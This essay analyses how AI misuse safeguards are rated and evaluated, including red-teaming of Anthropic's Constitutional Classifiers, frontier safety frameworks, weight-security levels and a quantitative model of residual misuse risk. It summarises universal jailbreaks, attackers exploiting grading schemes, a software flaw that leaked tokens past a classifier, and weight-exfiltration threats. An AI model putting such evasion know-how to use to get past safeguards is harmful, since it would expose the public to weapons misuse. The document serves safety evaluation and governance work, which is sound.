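| Level 3 attempts that succeeded | 0 of 300 | 12 of 300 |
| Harmless biology requests blocked | 4% | 0.5% |
| Rating | 3 | 2 |

The example uses 300 attempts because about that many are needed to support a limit of 1%. If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is just under 1% for 300 attempts. Srivastava gives 299 as the smallest number of trials with no successful attack that supports a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Attackers who learn from each failure break the first assumption, so the rating of 3 is a little doubtful even within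 the example. The loose setting is easier to judge because 12 successes in 300 attempts is 4%, well over the limit.

The strict setting blocks 4% of harmless requests, which is within the limit, so the classifier's potential level is 3. The company runs the classifier at 0.7, so the achieved level is 2. If its users send 50,000 harmless biology requests a day, the loose setting blocks 250 of them and the strict one would block 2,000. Reaching the higher level would mean 1,750 more refusals a day, which makes a product team's choice of 0.7 understandable.

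The company's safety case also covers cyber misuse and theft of the model's weights, so each level becomes a vector with three entries.

| | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Achieved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Potential | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Remedy | Reconfigure | None | Replace or supplement |

The case doesn't support release, because two of the three achieved levels are below their targets. For biology, the company can lower the threshold to 0.3 and retest the live system. If 2,000 refusals a day are too many, the company could keep the loose setting only for researchers whose identity it has checked, but that tier would need its own rating.

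The safeguards against cyber misuse need no work. They could be made stronger, but that wouldn't help with the other two entries, since a better cyber filter doesn't stop anyone from stealing weights.

The theft entry concerns the same four attackers doing something quite different, breaking into the company instead of talking to the model. The potential level is 2, so no available setting of the current server protections would stop a skilled intruder, and the company has to buy or build something. The evidence is different too. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an early draft of a standard for AI security, specify controls for personnel, buildings, suppliers and networks, none of which a red team would examine by sending prompts to a chatbot. (The 5 in that title belongs to another scale and couldn't go straight into this vector.)

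Suppose the company lowers the threshold and moves the weights to a more restricted network. New tests give an achieved vector of (3, 2, 3), which equals the target. The potential level of the old server protections is still 2 but no longer matters.

### Constitutional Classifiers at different settings

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented real case of one safeguard design at very different settings. Sharma and colleagues describe two classifiers. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trains both on synthetic examples generated by a language model from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block.

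Anthropic first tested a prototype safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer ten harmful questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, told the attackers how the system was built, and let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. It estimates that they spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but notes that this figure relies on self-reported hours and may be too high.

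None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. These figures may overstate the attackers' success, since the best reports mostly exploited the grading scheme, for example with very long answers that earned points through the amount of material they contained.

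The protection was strong, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Any reasonable limit on refusals would rule that out for a public assistant, so the red-team result doesn't support an achieved level for a product or a potential level as defined above. It does show that the design can be very hard to break when refusals hardly matter.

Anthropic then built a version that it could plausibly deploy. It added many more examples of harmless content, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. In automated tests using attacks held out from training, the model blocked over 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

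The 44% and 0.38% figures come from two different filters, not from one filter at a strict and a loose threshold. The later version was retrained from a different base model on a new constitution that covered only chemical weapons, and it was tested against automated attacks instead of people. A fairer comparison is between the prototype and a system that applied the improved method to the original subject matter. That system refused about 1.74% of traffic and blocked more of a sample of the old red-team attacks than the prototype did. Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be fully representative, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat the newer system.

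One incident from the red-teaming shows how achieved and potential levels can differ by accident. A report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but investigation showed that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers. A mistake in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) reach the user after the flag. The mistake weakened the system without making the classifier any worse, so tests of the classifier alone would have missed it.

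### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the two-classifier design again. In 695,000 queries, red teamers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of the attacks drew answers to all eight and took 27 hours of work on average.

The earlier red-teamers had found nothing of the kind, but the two results are consistent because the version attacked in 2026 used different classifiers, protected a newer model, and had thresholds that made it refuse about 0.07% of production traffic. Someone who knew only that "Constitutional Classifiers" had survived thousands of hours of attack would have expected too much of the 2026 version.

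The new system evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. A probe of the protected model's internal activity screens all traffic, using very little compute, and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier. In roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The refusal rate on a month of production traffic was 0.05%.

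| | Older design, tested again | New system |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 1 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Rate per thousand queries | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing overhead, older design = 100 | 100 | 3.5 |

The improvement is probably real, though the count of vulnerabilities is weak evidence by itself. At the older rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four high-risk findings on average, but if attempts are independent, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The fall in compute use is beyond doubt, and it matters for the potential level because it makes stronger settings practical.

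A footnote about an intermediate version is more worrying. Participants in the bounty programme never found an attack on that version that answered every question in near-full detail, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. On a scale that ranks attackers by strength, the version might have reached level 3 when tested by the participants and failed at level 4 when tested by the outside experts. The headline results for the final system come from the same kind of red-teaming as the programme's, so a cautious safety case would claim protection only against that sort of attacker and treat protection against stronger ones as an open question.

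Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on its scores. If that is the meaning here, the paper gives good evidence of a potential level at a clearly workable setting, and most of what a developer would need for an achieved level. The developer would still have to confirm that the live product runs the same versions at the same thresholds, and that the surrounding software stops an answer when the classifier flags it. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, and on Srivastava's ladder, a control that a team has measured itself can be "observed" at most. It becomes "verified" only after someone independent has checked the evidence.

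### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for each. A claim such as "the model is protected against skilled individuals" is then ambiguous, because it could be true of one release and false of the other.

Tests of what the model can do without safeguards apply to both releases, as does much of the risk assessment. The achieved levels for misuse must be tested separately for each release. The misuse targets may also differ if different people have access to each. But the target for weight theft should be the same for both, because a thief who ran a stolen copy would have the same model under either name.

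### Credit for protection that nobody has switched on

The obvious objection to publishing a potential level is that people will treat it as already achieved. A company whose filter runs at level 2 could advertise that it is "capable of level 3", and a customer or a busy official might remember only the 3. Industrial buyers have integrators who know that a product certificate doesn't establish the safety of a particular plant, but most readers of AI safety claims have no such expert to rely on.

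The worry has some basis in how companies already write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one provider's framework because it describes only "potential" tests of its safeguards, as examples of what the provider might do. Here "potential" describes the tests rather than the protection, but in both cases a reader could mistake a possibility for a fact.

Leaving out the potential level, however, wouldn't remove the temptation to present potential results as achieved ones. Developers will keep testing safeguards at strict settings and publishing the results, because this shows them what a design can do. Sharma and colleagues disclosed their prototype's 44% refusal rate, but a summary that mentions only the thousands of hours of red-teaming presents a potential result, or something less, without labelling it. Requiring every such result to carry the label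 "potential", with the achieved level next to it, would make the two harder to confuse.

A developer should state the potential level together with the settings that produce it and the share of harmless requests those settings block. It should never publish the potential level without the target and achieved levels, and it should not cite the potential level in its argument for release. Srivastava has similar rules, under which a control counts towards a decision only with evidence that it works, and one that misses its threshold in tests stays at "designed" however good the design looks.

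A developer that can tighten a threshold within an hour of noticing an attack has a safer system than one with no stricter setting available, but this protection comes from the whole response, not the setting alone. The developer would have to show that it notices attacks reliably, that someone has the authority to change the threshold at any hour, and that the change takes effect before the attacker gets what they want. If it rehearses all this on the live system and the response is fast enough, the procedure is part of the live configuration and counts towards the achieved level. For biological misuse, the rehearsal could easily fail, since one complete answer may be all the attacker needs.

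Even with these rules, some readers will pick out the highest number. A developer that publishes for a general audience could reasonably give only the target and achieved levels, and share the potential level with the engineers, customers and reviewers who have to choose a remedy.

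## The case for showing that a required standard has been met

Customers and regulators might not need three levels if everyone had agreed beforehand which safeguards a model of a given ability must have. The developer would test what its model can do, look up the safeguards required for that ability, and show that they are in place. Similarly, a building inspector checks the doors and sprinklers against the fire code without having to estimate how likely a fire is.

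The best argument for this approach is that the requirement can be set before there is pressure to launch. Suppose a developer has finished a model and announced a launch date, and a rival has just released something similar. If the developer only now decides how much protection is enough, everyone involved has a reason to settle for the protection already in place. If it had published its requirement two years earlier, when nobody knew which launch the requirement would delay, it would have to meet it, break it or rewrite it in public. The release rule in the three-level scheme also requires a target fixed before testing, but it lets each developer choose that target, which an industry-wide standard would not.

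Compliance with a standard is also easier to check. An outsider can confirm fairly quickly that two people must approve any access to a model's weights, but judging an argument that theft is unlikely takes time and expertise. If two developers work to the same standard, a buyer can compare them without studying either one's safety case.

Commitments made in advance seem to change what companies do. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers, which it needed to meet its own standard. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version in 2023. Companies aren't neutral judges of their own policies, and Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway. Still, a launch requirement could plausibly lead a company to pay for a filter that annoys some of its customers.

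### What developers' frameworks require

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. A policy can describe those safeguards by their outcome (for example, a novice cannot get serious help with a weapon), by specific measures (such as filters and identity checks), or by both.

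Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, used both. One of its thresholds, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at this threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which consisted of a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft of the weights.

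Each standard began with a required outcome. Deployment safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and security safeguards had to protect the model weights well against most attackers. The deployment standard then listed seven criteria and the security standard listed four. Some criteria also described outcomes, such as red-teaming that shows realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help. Others were closer to checklist items, such as the expectation that roughly 5–10% of employees would work on security.

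The policy also required Anthropic to write a report arguing that it met the standard. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether it did. If Anthropic couldn't show that the safeguards were good enough, it had to restrict the model, and in the extreme case withdraw it or delete its weights. It also had to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

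The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical thresholds. In biology, as METR quotes them, a High model gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In both cases the framework requires an outcome, which is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an appendix gives example measures.

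Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse, the company must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept it before general release. To protect model weights from theft, the framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale.

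| Framework | Safeguards against misuse | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Outcome and criteria | Outcome and fairly specific measures |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Outcome, with example measures | Outcome, with example measures |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Outcome, argued in a safety case | A RAND level, which has both |

The thresholds are less comparable than they seem from their names. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft also has a High level, which covers meaningful help with a known weapon for a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science education, but it rates the same kind of help for a low-skilled person as Critical. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, sets its biological threshold at someone with only introductory biology experience. The baselines also differ, since OpenAI measures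 a model's help against the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic against those available in 2023. A buyer comparing models that two companies rated High would therefore need to read both companies' definitions.

### Security levels for model weights

RAND's levels come from its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and each is defined by the attacker that a system can probably stop.

| RAND level | Attacker |
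|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major states' intelligence services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND's scale combines an outcome for each level with a list of recommended security measures. Its level numbers don't correspond to Anthropic's. For example, RAND's level 3 covers insiders, while version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded the employees with the most access from the threats ASL-3 covers.

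Nobody can yet meet the Level 5 target. RAND called it "currently not possible", a phrase Anthropic quotes, and expected companies to need help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is working towards 2028 or 2029. Publishing the requirement this early makes sense because a company can't build a secure data centre in the month before a launch. A company that learns the building requirements only in 2028 will have to choose between a long delay and a lower standard.

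The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes a more flexible approach. Each signatory sets a "security goal" that names the threat actors its security must stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and reflect what the company's models can do now and are likely to do soon. The Code then lists security measures, many of which a signatory may replace with others that achieve the same objective. The Code therefore specifies both an outcome and measures, but the developer decides how far the outcome goes beyond the minimum. According to METR, the Code also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This last condition should stop a developer from leaving the next tier undefined until a model reaches it.

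Defining a level by attacker makes its purpose clear but makes conformance hard to test. A company cannot hire a hostile intelligence service to attack its servers, so an assessor has to use simulated attackers or fall back on the list of measures. The methods for this are immature. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the work that AI security most needs. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such services. The gap still seems real, and it leaves auditors of AI companies as much room to disagree as assessors have over a plant's achieved level.

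### The first use of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The release is probably the best public example of a developer trying to show that it meets a standard it had set for itself in advance.

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it was applying the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. The policy worked as intended, since Anthropic responded to uncertainty by adding protection.

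The claim about misuse was stronger. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, concludes that the safeguards meet the Deployment Standard. To reach this conclusion, Anthropic interpreted "robust to persistent attempts" as requiring it to identify the most likely routes by which a model could help someone make such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in those routes. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, for instance as also covering unlikely routes.

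The company worried mainly about a universal jailbreak, because it expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A filter that blocks most of those answers, together with fixes that often take one to ten days, could therefore stop the amateur's project even if a few answers got through. The company said that protection was weaker where a small amount of help would be enough.

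The largest body of evidence came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their answers were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's, although this is partly because people moved on as soon as an answer passed.

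But Anthropic deployed different classifiers. They were smaller and had a lower target for wrongful refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to break. According to a footnote in the activation report, they also focused exclusively on biological weapons at launch, whereas the challenge had tested chemical ones. The challenge is therefore much stronger evidence for the general method than for the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

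Anthropic tested the release versions through automated evaluations, its own staff, outside partners and a bounty programme. These tests found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had a remedy for each. The results are more relevant to the live configuration than those of the challenge, but the public summary describes them in less detail.

### Measures that are present but weak

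For security, the published evidence mostly describes controls. Anthropic reports more than 100 new controls and includes a table listing the measures for each criterion of the standard. A reader can check that every row has an entry, and this kind of conformance makes standards attractive, but the entries vary widely in how much evidence they provide.

Limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold a large model's weights is a sound idea because the weights fill a very big file, but its effectiveness depends on how low the limit is. In a hypothetical example, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second it would take almost 116 days, which would give the company a good chance of noticing. Both systems would pass a check for whether outgoing data is limited. Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" and expected them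 to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, so by its own account the measure was in place before it could do its intended job.

Staffing has the same problem in a milder form. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and security-adjacent roles, just inside the range of 5–10%. That figure is easy to verify, but it is weak evidence of whether a criminal group could steal the weights. A company could reach the range by changing who counts as "security-adjacent", though nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

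An outcome requirement avoids this weakness, because a limit that doesn't slow a thief down clearly fails it. But someone has to judge whether the outcome has been reached, and in this case the judge was the company that wanted to release the model. To work well, a list needs numbers and tests attached to its items, and an outcome requirement needs an assessor who didn't write it.

### Lowering the target

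A developer can also meet a required standard by changing it. Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic brought into force version 2.2 of its policy, which changed a footnote on insiders in the Security Standard. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers that the company had to stop, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have overestimated the protection.

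Anthropic describes this as a minor revision. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the threat behind CBRN-3 involves many people having access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access. Second, only a few employees could steal the weights.

The first reason is fair, but the second is weaker. One employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy, so the number of possible thieves matters less than whether any of them tries. Anthropic still required employees to get a second person's approval before accessing the weights, which gave some protection. It did not publish enough to show whether it would have met the old standard.

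Earlier cases date from October 2024, when Anthropic listed several ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy set the interval at six months, and Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led to rushed testing. One group of evaluations had not been built to establish the sixfold safety buffer in the old policy. The new policy dropped the number, with Anthropic saying that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence. Both explanations are reasonable, but a developer that replaces each requirement it misses will always appear to comply with the current version.

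In March 2025 the company also dropped a commitment about setting standards in advance. It had promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It said it made the change because dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups.

### What version 3.0 changed

The largest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

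The current edition, version 3.4, includes a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to succeed, which would probably mean security around RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. ASL-3 was never meant to stop a state that specifically targets the company. In the three-level scheme, Anthropic's recommendation is a target, and its published plan falls short of that target.

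Anthropic must still delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else and has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is as good as theirs. In other cases it may pause but doesn't have to.

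Anthropic also stopped listing controls for future levels, an approach it had found "overly rigid". It now describes the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should address. ASL-3 is still used as a name for the protections on existing models. Public roadmaps set goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months covers the protections in place and the remaining risk. The policy therefore relies somewhat less on showing conformance and more on making a safety case.

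Anthropic gives three main reasons. The first is that governments had not acted as it had hoped. The second is that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. The third is that capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests that would once have ruled out danger, while slower studies finished only after stronger models had appeared.

The last reason is a problem for any standard that depends on a trigger. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Treating an ambiguous model as dangerous is easy when the required safeguards are manageable, as ASL-3 turned out to be. When the next set might take years to build,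 the same rule could stop a company for that long because of a test result that nobody can interpret, and the company will be under great pressure to change the rule.

Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Its choice was more honest, since outsiders can now see that the company doesn't expect to reach the recommended level on its own. It also shows the limit of a promise a company makes to itself, because Anthropic kept the fixed standard while it was reasonably practical to meet and dropped it before the levels where it would have required the most.

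### Whether publishing a target is enough

Defenders of preset standards can reply that critics know about all these changes because the standards were public. Anthropic committed to publishing each new version before it took effect, with a log of the differences. Critics of the insider footnote can find the old and new wording, the date of the change and the company's reasons. A company that promises only "appropriate" security can lower its protection without changing the wording of its promise.

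*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports this reply, but also suggests that few companies are entitled to use it. The study scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers argue that an explicit risk tolerance makes any later weakening visible. They also found commitments that had been weakened without clear justification, and note that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic had the highest score, so some of the best-documented retreats in the industry come from the company with the most detailed commitments. Counting visible changes would therefore be a poor way to rank developers.

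Laws could penalize developers that ignore their published targets. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the study reports fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as one. A company can still amend its framework to avoid a violation. It may also prefer to publish a vague framework, because a vague one is harder to violate. A regulator that set the minimum itself would remove both options, and its standard would be closer to the fire code than anything developers have written for themselves.

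Even a perfect change log records only changes to the target. In the insider case, the log shows exactly which attackers Anthropic removed from the requirement, but the ASL-3 reports assess security only under the new wording. Whenever a developer relaxes a requirement, it could fill this gap with little effort by publishing how well its safeguards met the old requirement on the day of the change.

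## The case for estimating the remaining risk directly

Neither a published target nor a level label shows how much risk remains. Suppose two developers accurately rate their safeguards at level 3, enough to stop a skilled individual with a month to spend. One offers its model to a few hundred researchers whose identities it has checked, and the other to half a billion people. A well-funded team of experts could defeat either set of safeguards, and such a team is much more likely to be among the half billion. The second system therefore leaves more risk, although both have the same label.

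One response is to state the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) in the safety case and compare it with a limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* comes close to this when it asks for safety cases showing that misuse risk is "tolerably low", but deciding what counts as low requires a number.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require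 companies to reduce a risk that falls between two such limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

### AISI's five steps

AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse take a developer part of the way to a risk estimate. They recommend five steps:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve. It can start from its own usage policy, turning a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks into a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Ideally it also names the threat actors and its assumptions.
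2. It describes the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It gathers evidence that they work, such as red-team results, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of this evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. AISI would like developers to share this justification with outside reviewers and perhaps publish a redacted version.

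A developer could complete all five steps without estimating a single probability. The fifth step asks whether the evidence is sufficient but gives no rule for deciding. In a later post, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute asks which measurements of a safeguard matter and what thresholds on them would correspond to a given level of risk. It offers the example safety case from Clymer and colleagues as one possible answer. (Three of the paper's six authors work at the institute, so this isn't an independent endorsement.)

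### Measuring the effort to get past the safeguards

The top claim in the example is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold. The harm could be measured in deaths per year or financial damage. To support the claim, the developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards.

Threat experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of a dangerous project. They keep the requests from the safeguard developers, who could otherwise tune the safeguards to them. The red team can phrase the requests however it likes, work through them in any order, and submit an answer for grading as often as every five minutes. A real attacker has to take the project's steps in order and gets no grades, so the test should overstate how quickly attackers succeed.

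Red-teaming contractors receive a wage plus a bonus for doing well, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the others. Clymer and colleagues advise against using red-teamers who own shares in the developer, because shareholders would gain from a release and might not try their hardest.

Account bans and identity checks need special treatment. Red-teamers would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks if the developer kept banning their accounts. The developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate to account for methods that testers can't legally use.

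Daily retraining causes the opposite problem. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get every request answered in one afternoon, before the next update. In the example, experts think a real novice can't use more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer retrains after every three successes or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The result is a curve for each red-teamer that plots the number of requests they got answered against the time they spent evading safeguards. The developer combines the curves and extends the trend.

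### Turning effort into expected harm

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Clymer and colleagues use a related idea, but they add it up over everyone who might try and express it as expected damage. They assume that safeguards reduce risk by costing attackers time, so that more of them give up. Their model needs the following inputs, in slightly simplified notation:

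- a is the expected number of attempts a year. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks on the project.
- D is the expected damage from each success.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time t that people are willing to spend.
- p₀(t) is the chance of success after time t without the assistant, p₁(t) the chance with an unprotected assistant, and p₂(t) the chance with the safeguarded one.
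- Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant.
- E(r) is the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The expected damage per year without the assistant, and with the safeguarded one, is then

R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

and the risk the assistant adds is U = R₂ − R₀. (The paper prints p₁ in the formula for R₀. This seems to be a misprint, because its definitions call for p₀, and with p₁ the subtraction would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unprotected one.)

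One more equation connects the red team's result to the rest:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

A novice with the unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. With the safeguards, the same novice reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later.

Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. Threat experts estimate a, D, f and p₀ from judgement, and p₁ and Q partly from tests of what the model can do without safeguards. The paper gives no values for a or D, and refers readers to an interactive website for the settings behind its plots. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

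They also list six assumptions, "some of which are false", though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, they assume that a novice needs at least two weeks on the project to succeed, that attempts are independent, and that novices send the safeguarded assistant the same requests they would send an unprotected one. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The last assumption looks doubtful, since a helpful assistant might also persuade more people to try.

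### A small case by hand

All the numbers here are invented. A dangerous project requires 100 answers. An unprotected assistant gives a novice five useful answers a day, so the project takes 20 days. The red team finds that getting all 100 answers past the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 80. Without any assistant, the project takes 200 days.

Each year 100 people make an attempt. Of these, 40% would keep going for 20 days, 4% for 80 days and 1% for 200 days. Anyone who gets to the end has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people. Nobody can succeed before the end, so the integral is the product of four numbers: the number of attempts, the share of people who get to the end, their chance of success and the deaths per success.

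| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days needed | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| People who persist | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Expected successes a year | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Deaths added by the assistant | – | 39 | 3 |

The safeguards remove 36 of the 39 added deaths. If the developer's limit is five added deaths a year, the system passes.

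The weakest of these inputs is probably the number of attempts, because there is no record of how many people plan mass murder. The assistant adds 30 deaths, six times the limit, if the true figure is 1,000 attempts a year, but only 0.3 if it is 10. The red team's findings are the same in both cases. A tenfold error in the chance of success or the number of deaths would have the same effect, and tenfold errors in both could raise the answer from 3 to 300.

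An error in the estimate of persistence can be worse still. If 40% of people, rather than 4%, would keep going for 80 days, the assistant would add 39 deaths, as many as it would without safeguards, because everyone the delay was supposed to discourage would carry on. If the assistant's existence doubled the number of people who try, and nothing else changed, it would add 7 deaths and the system would fail.

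The risk estimate also depends on the red team's result. Suppose a new jailbreak cuts the extra time from 60 days to 20, and 15% of people would persist for the resulting 40 days. The assistant then adds 14 deaths a year. The developer can detect this change by testing, unlike a change in the number of attackers.

### Updating the estimate after release

Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing. In their example, the developer follows three policies. It doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, its red team keeps searching for jailbreaks for months at a time, and may look for them online or buy them on black markets with a novice's budget. If the estimated risk is approaching the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

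The paper calls the one-month period arbitrary but tests it with a simulation. In the simulation, attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day someone publishes a universal jailbreak, after which the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People in the middle of an attempt speed up but still need time to finish, so the risk rises gradually. With the paper's settings, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

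The three-month estimate depends on those settings, and a developer that starts just below its limit would have less time. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. That seems optimistic for a jailbreak that is reported in the news.

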